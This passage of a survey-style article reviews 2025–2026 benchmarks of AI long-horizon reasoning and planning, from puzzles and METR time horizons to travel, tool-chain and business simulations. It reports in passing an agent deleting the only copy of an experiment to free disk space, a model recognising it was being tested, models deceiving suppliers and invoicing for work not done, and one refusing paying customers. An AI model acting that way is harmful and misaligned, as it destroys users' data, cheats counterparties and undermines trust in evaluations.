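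GPT-5.2's success rates show how much those few steps matter:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One call per move (%) | With voting (%) | With lookahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle 96% of the time but never solved the 255-move one. A simple limit on length can't explain this. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the puzzle.

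Pushkin and Abbé devised the lookahead method. When the first answers disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. The harness then pools the predictions for the disputed move. This works because a model often gets a hard step right when it starts from an earlier position, even if it fails when it starts at that step. But on the 195-move puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with lookahead, compared with 1.5 million with voting alone.

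### LongCoT: hard problems made of manageable steps

*LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the same idea from these narrow puzzles to 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short to state and has a checkable answer, but solving it requires a network of interdependent steps that takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The designers say that frontier models can handle each step individually, so failures must come from the length of the reasoning.

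At release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. A model can score this low while getting most steps right. If a problem had 100 dependent steps, a model with a 97.7% chance of getting each step right would solve about 9.8% of such problems, and one with a 99.3% chance would solve about half. Modest gains in reliability could therefore raise scores on a test like this quickly. No results for newer models appear to be public, so it's unclear whether this has happened.

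### Is single-pass generation the limit?

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that the way language models generate text by itself limits how long an answer can stay correct, even on tasks with no branches or ambiguity. A model can't erase a token once it has written it. If every token carries some risk of error and nothing corrects the errors, a long enough answer will go wrong.

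That weak form of the claim is true, but it applies equally to a person copying digits without checking them. The evidence is against the stronger claim that single-pass generation sets a fixed limit on how far a model can get. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both write one token at a time, but their limits on the addition task differed by a factor of 18. A model can also correct itself within a single pass by writing a better answer later on. On the larger Checker Jumping puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could write several moves in a row than when it started fresh at every move.

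A different explanation is limited memory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proposes letting a model call itself on parts of a problem, each with its own context. It proves that any computable problem can be divided so that each part needs exponentially less context than working through the problem in one sequence. The proof doesn't guarantee that a model will find such a division or get each part right. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, models miscopied the board even when the context held little more than the instructions and one position.

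Reliability on individual steps explains the results on sums, corridors and checkers better than a general limit on length does. But none of those tasks involves much choice. When a model has to choose, it can carry out a step perfectly and still be wrong to take it, as when it stacks red on yellow too early in the three-block puzzle. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that agents that pick the best-looking step each time make early commitments they can't undo. It finds that looking even one step ahead avoids traps that defeat every strategy based only on scoring the next step. If so, more accurate execution won't be enough for tasks that involve choices.

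### Mistakes that agents don't notice

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens ordinary tasks for tool-using agents by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As tasks grew longer, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came earliest on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks.

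To find out why, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven types, after checking its judgements against a person's on 40 runs. They attributed 72.5% of failures to problems that arose as the agent worked, such as misreading the instructions, making a bad plan, missing a change in the environment or building on an earlier mistake. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. In one case of forgetting, an agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones but later put a refurbished one in the cart, even though the requirement was still in its context.

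Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems, and recommend better planning methods and memory. The recommendation is reasonable, but HORIZON's curves cover only two models, neither the strongest available, so they provide little evidence of how a stronger model would perform.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied what happens after an agent makes a mistake. They assembled 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and bioinformatics, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. In runs with a mistake, the agent solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% it never noticed that anything was wrong. When agents did notice, it was usually because they had received an error message from the environment.

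Feedback greatly helped agents recover from their mistakes. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed problems they had missed. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had less feedback for finding and confirming a fix. With these success rates as very rough values for $c$, the formula above gives a feasible task length about 3.6 times as long as without recovery for software tasks, but only about 1.2 times as long for terminal tasks.

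Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. The figures for terminal work were 5.3% and 58.1%. This looks like self-conditioning in real work, but the evidence is weaker than in the addition experiment because nobody planted the errors. A hard task would produce clusters of mistakes even if no mistake caused another.

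The runs also suggest that Sinha and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't extend to all long tasks. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from an earlier problem. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. About 43% of the failed runs declined gradually, with no single turning point.

A run can pass its final check despite a destructive step along the way. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still counted the task as solved. In software and terminal work, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct.

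A second model that reads the record afterwards usually fails to find the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. At best, the models located 26.8% of first mistakes in software runs and 32.3% in terminal runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Requiring the exact step made the test demanding, but two human annotators working separately agreed fairly well on which step it was. This weakness also limits the value of repeated attempts. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten agents in which sampling more runs didn't reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which of their attempts had worked.

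Training does seem to improve a model's ability to find mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on the annotated runs, and it located first mistakes better than the frontier models did. They then used it to choose the most promising of several finished runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, choosing from five runs per task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where Scout had only about three runs per task to choose from, the rate rose less, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

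## 2025 to 2026: the length of task a model can finish

Researchers can count the moves in a corridor or a checkers puzzle, but they cannot count the steps needed to find a bug in a large program. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to define a model's *time horizon*. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

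### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 automatically scored tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script. Longer ones include converting data to a new format after working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 (8 hours).

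The researchers then timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, working in a harness that gave it tools. Every run counted as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

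$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is its 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on half-hour tasks, 5 of 10 on two-hour tasks and 2 of 10 on eight-hour tasks. A curve with $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 1 passes through all three points. The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. The curve also predicts 67% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks, though the model attempted neither length. For the real models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

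### From two seconds to about twelve hours

The first results, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

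Growth since then has been faster. The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues, METR's public tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR changed its task set during this period, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
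| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared ten months after o3. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to about five hours in that time, and even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is slightly above that. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this much too conservative.

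The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But none took more than 30 hours, so the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is far longer than any task METR had tested. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

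In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months. That is much shorter than the original paper's seven months, but not far from the 143 days Kwa and colleagues had calculated from 2024 models alone.

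### How reliable are the figures?

The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger recruits tended to take the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

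The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours lowered the whole curve. The essay criticizes drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks.

In March, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the same model, a fivefold gap between its two horizons would shrink to less than twofold. So some of the apparent unreliability of models on shorter tasks may come from the choice of curve.

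In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the evidence of steady growth in earlier years more than it weakens the recent evidence, because leading models have had horizons above 30 minutes since early 2025.

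### Human time is not a count of planning steps

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This requires tracking state and replanning.

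The number of hours a task takes a person doesn't measure how much planning it needs. People spend some of that time looking things up and typing, while models often know the facts already and can write a program in one go. A task that takes a person eight hours may therefore take a model relatively few steps.

On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six. The random slips behind the $p^n$ arithmetic therefore can't explain most of these results. Tasks of similar length must differ greatly in how hard they are for the model, and on many of them it seems to lack something it needs, so more attempts would not help.

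Kwa and colleagues also reviewed a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and o1:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or finishing too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it solved more of the easy ones. Still, the clearest change is that o1 rarely repeated a failed action. Models can evidently extend their time horizon by hours by recovering better from mistakes, without making much better initial plans.

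### Do visual and physical tasks follow the same curve?

A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a model can find its way through a building. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) lists simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics among the areas where the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Models still fail at some problems in these areas that people solve very quickly.

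In July 2025, METR compared several areas in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, but were growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, visual computer use seemed to follow the same curve about two years behind.

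The evidence on physical tasks was less encouraging. Tesla's self-driving software was improving at only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. If that rate were typical, physical tasks would fall further behind software tasks. But Tesla's software is one product and isn't a general-purpose language model, so it is weak evidence about how such models would do in a robot. Clicking through menus is also different from remembering the layout of a town. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

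### Faster progress at Anthropic

The newest evidence about the pace of improvement comes from METR, which concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data.

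The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

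METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, but with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check how strongly it supports the conclusion.

This index and the time horizon measure different things, so a doubled rate on the index doesn't mean that the time horizon is doubling twice as often. It also doesn't show that planning in particular has sped up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check.

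### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Most jobs have no program that checks the result. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, though, and METR later found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole.

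The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America gives no human comparison for the first task.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the companies' models' time horizons on METR's tasks. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may be due to the estimates, which extend beyond the range that METR could measure well.

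Another part of Naam's gap may come from whose time is measured. METR mostly times contractors who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time their own staff need, this difference could explain much of the gap. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to only about 40 minutes to 2.5 hours of an experienced employee's work.

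Progress on less tidy work has still been fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. An agent succeeds only if judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

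This is good evidence that the gains extend beyond software with automatic tests, because people judge the finished work. It is weaker evidence about planning, because an agent can fail by losing track of a client's requirements or by producing an ugly animation, and both failures count the same in the score.

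## 2026: itineraries, tool chains and simulated companies

Itineraries are easier to judge than freelance projects because a program can check each price, opening time and travel time. They are still hard to plan because choices that work individually may conflict with each other.

Suppose a woman has $250 for a Monday and Tuesday in a small town. She wants to see the castle ($30) and the museum ($20, closed on Mondays) and take the boat trip that leaves at 13:00 each day ($40). Meals will cost $60 and her hotel $120. She plans to see the castle on Monday, then visit the museum and take the boat on Tuesday. Every stop is open when she gets there and every price is reasonable, but the total is $270, which is $20 over her budget.

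A hotel on the edge of town costs $80, which would bring the total down to $230. But the first bus from there reaches the museum at 11:30 and the visit takes two hours, so she would miss Tuesday's boat. To keep the cheaper hotel, she has to take the boat on Monday and visit the castle on Tuesday afternoon.

If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are her choices and $c(x_i)$ is what each one costs, the budget $B$ is a *joint constraint*:

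$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i) \le B.$$

No single choice breaks the plan, so checking the choices one at a time won't reveal the problem. Six choices with five options each give a planner only 30 options to check individually, but 15,625 possible combinations.

As with TravelPlanner, all-or-nothing scoring lowers the results further. The $270 plan would score zero, the same as a plan for the wrong town.

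### Itineraries in six cities

In *DeepPlanning* (ACL 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues argue that most long tests of agents focus on reasoning at each step and neglect limits on the whole plan, such as total time or money. In their benchmark, agents plan multi-day trips and shop for several products. Both tasks require the agent to look up facts missing from the request, meet detailed requirements for single items, and find the best combination within the overall limits. Even frontier models struggled. Zhang and colleagues found that explicit reasoning and calling several tools at once were important for getting good results efficiently.

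*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, London, New York and Cape Town using Google Maps data. Agents can look up places, routes, weather and local events. The 1,088 tasks with unchanging conditions fall into seven categories. One is planning itineraries, such as three days in Shanghai with a fixed arrival time, hotel check-in and check-out, public transport and a daily budget. Another is coordinating several people, such as arranging dinner for three people who set out from different places at different times.

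| Model | Itineraries (%) | Arrangements for several people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8.7 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.7 | 33.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 2.0 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1.3 | 43.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 36.4 |

No model got more than 9% of the itineraries right, and the average was 3.4%. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test any GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models, so these scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. They also limited each turn to 10,000 tokens, which may have cut short some of the reasoning.

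Arrangements for several people, such as dinner for three, were the easiest of the seven categories, averaging 30.8%, even though they also have joint constraints. Joint constraints alone therefore can't explain the very low scores on itineraries. An itinerary is a longer chain of decisions, each restricting the later ones, and it gives a strict scorer more chances to find a fault. A model that met each of 20 independent requirements 88.5% of the time would meet all 20 only 8.7% of the time, so a score this low is compatible with itineraries that are mostly right.

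Some tasks also require evidence, so a correct answer fails if the agent never looked up the facts that support it. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort the failures from all seven categories, 37.3% came mainly from claims about places that the agent had no evidence for, and another 20.4% from failing to turn the request into suitable searches. In total, 82.5% were problems with finding, checking or combining evidence. Errors in spatial reasoning and vision were much less common. Most failures seem to come from handling information rather than putting stops in a workable order, though the proportions may differ for itineraries alone.

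### When the city changes

For 149 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues made a second version in which conditions change while the agent works. For example, one restaurant might become unavailable while another extends its hours. The agent has to discover these changes for itself. The average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when the simulation also included irrelevant events.

An experiment with three of the models separated finding out about a change from dealing with it:

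| Conditions | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 21.9 |
| Changes occur, and the agent receives every relevant update | 16.3 |
| The agent has to discover the changes | 7.2 |
| The agent has to discover them among irrelevant events | 5.4 |

Having to adjust the plan lowered scores by 5.6 points, and having to discover the changes lowered them by another 9.1. Missing information was therefore the larger problem. The agents could have obtained it, but they made 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time.

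Agents often failed even when they knew what had changed. Among runs in which the agent had seen every relevant change, only 43.1% ended in a correct decision. In another 36.4%, the agent described the changes correctly but chose wrongly, which is a failure of replanning.

Models that scored about the same in a fixed city could score very differently in a changing one. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 26.2% to 14.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 22.8% to 2.7%. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 25.9 queries per task, compared with 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but more queries didn't reliably reveal more of the changes. Agents had to recheck the facts their plans depended on.

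### Finding a path through 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests planning with software tools rather than blocks. It gave ten models 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. Each tool takes some pieces of information and returns others. For example, one might take an order number and return the status of a refund. The solutions are chains of at least five calls, in which the result of one call is the input for another.

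The agent can't see the whole library, so it has to search for tools. It can search forwards, for tools that use the information it has, or backwards, for tools that produce the information it needs. As in the path-star graph, working backwards from the goal can show which of several possible first steps is useful. The models that searched backwards more often tended to score higher, but with only ten models, several of them small and weak, this may just reflect general ability.

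Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. GPT-5.4 Mini solved only 3.1%, but more than half of its tool calls were invalid, so its score is a poor measure of its planning.

Liu and colleagues then blocked some of the tools needed for a solution, always leaving at least one path open. An agent that searched for a blocked tool found a substitute that didn't do the job. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one path remained, and to 11.36% when that was the longest path.

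Some substitutes returned an error message, and others did a related but different job. The most harmful kind silently returned a useless value, such as "tuna" for a refund's status, which agents sometimes passed on to other tools. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents rarely notice a mistake without an error message.

The failures without any blocking are better evidence of bad planning. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the model made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed, 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs came when the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward, so lack of information was usually not the cause.

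Agents tended to choose tools from their most recent searches, even though the useful tool had often appeared earlier. Forgetting can explain only part of this, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool reappeared in recent results after the agent had gone off course. When an agent tried to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models improved by less than five percentage points.

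### Whole plans and single steps

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models two kinds of planning test. In one, the model writes a complete plan with all its tool calls. In the other, it sees the earlier actions and their results and chooses the next one to three actions.

A language model marked each answer correct only if it was logical, workable and complete. It also graded each answer from 0 to 1, giving partial credit when the faults were minor. The table shows half of the models.

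| Model | Whole plans correct (%) | Whole plans, average grade | Next steps correct (%) | Next steps, average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 0.91 | 77.4 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 0.89 | 80.1 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 0.86 | 77.3 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 0.81 | 69.2 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8 | 0.64 | 60.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 0.62 | 57.6 | 0.73 |

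All 12 models were correct more often when choosing the next steps. Because the two sets of scores come from different problems, Sun and colleagues also made a paired comparison on the same 300 underlying problems and again found a systematic gap in difficulty within models.

The apparent gap between whole plans and single actions depends heavily on the scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 13 points worse at whole plans by the strict measure, but its average grades were equal. GPT-5's grade was higher for whole plans. A long plan has more places for a small fault, and under strict scoring one fault is enough to fail it. Scoring doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-235B were worse at whole plans by both measures. A grade of 0.8 also may not mean the same for a long plan as for a single action.

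The higher scores for next steps also do not mean that agents would finish more tasks by working that way. The test gives the model a correct record of earlier steps before every decision, whereas a working agent has to continue from its own mistakes.

Working step by step made models less prone to distraction. When Sun and colleagues added between two and ten irrelevant tools, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 22.0 points on whole plans but by 6.7 on next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 12.3 and 0.9 points, respectively.

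Sun and colleagues also gave the models impossible tasks, which they should have refused. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%, respectively. At least on contradictory tasks, both models did better than o1-preview did on impossible block puzzles. But a model that doesn't detect a missing date may invent one and build a logical plan around it.

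### A simulated year in business

Business simulations have no single correct plan, and they score an agent by the money it ends up with. *YC-Bench*, by He, Jain and colleagues, had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, three times each. The model starts with $200,000, chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and has to meet a growing payroll. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who inflate the amount of work. The harness deletes old parts of the record, so a model can keep what it has learned only by writing it in a scratchpad.

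Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with $1.00 million. Half of the models ended with less money than they started with. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on PlanBench-XL, averaged only $66,000 and went bankrupt in one of its three runs. Three runs are too few to rank models precisely, but a difference that large suggests the two tests require different abilities.

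Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Accepting their contracts mainly shows poor judgement about whom to trust, and the three best models accepted far fewer. Other failures look more like bad planning. Seven models often assigned employees who were too slow to meet a deadline, or spread employees over too many jobs at once. He and colleagues attribute these mistakes to poor estimates, because the models had complete information about the employees' skills and the work required.

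A third problem was that models failed to follow sound plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scratchpad contained the rule "one task at a time", but the model ran an average of 7.2 tasks at once. Grok 4.20 Beta correctly identified its problems but did nothing about them.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the harness provides notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, at $15,515. Until then, the best score had risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month.

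Newer models haven't always done better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5's $11,182, while GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

Fable 5.2 had recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the simulation includes dishonest suppliers. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The low score may therefore reflect excessive caution more than an inability to plan for a year.

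High scores are also an ambiguous measure of planning, because some of the money came from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

### Real customers

Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent got permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about a month, the café spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot earlier orders because they had dropped out of its context window, which would explain duplicate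 orders but not why it bought the tomatoes.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each had a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours.

The largest such trial began on 30 November 2026. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had 77 hours to make a profit, starting with $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email. The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

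| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses don't include the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). But a ranking by profit does favour inaction when every business loses money.

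Claude Fable 5.2 sold funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, among other things. The funeral business had the highest revenue, $338, but also the largest loss, $503. Faisal attributes the model's losses to heavy advertising.

Andon Labs concluded that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The trial had no human competitors, and many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours. The closest human comparison is the share of ad clicks that led to a sale, which was 1.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and is typically about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and spending, the model's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710. Nearly all of its loss could therefore have come from weak offers or unconvincing websites, even if its planning was sound.

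## 2026: mazes and routes given as text or grids

Solving a maze requires both planning and navigation, and unlike a simulated business, a maze has a definite right answer. Researchers can also describe a maze entirely in text, which rules out weak vision as a cause of failure. But the text format they choose can change the model's score.

### Two ways to write the same maze

In this small maze, S is the start, E is the exit, dots are open squares and # marks a wall:

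```
S . # .
# . . .
. . # #
# . . E
```

Here is the same maze as a list of links between neighbouring open squares. Each square is labelled (row, column), so the start is (1,1) and the exit is (4,4).

```
(3,2)-(4,2)   (1,1)-(1,2)   (2,3)-(2,4)   (4,3)-(4,4)   (2,2)-(3,2)
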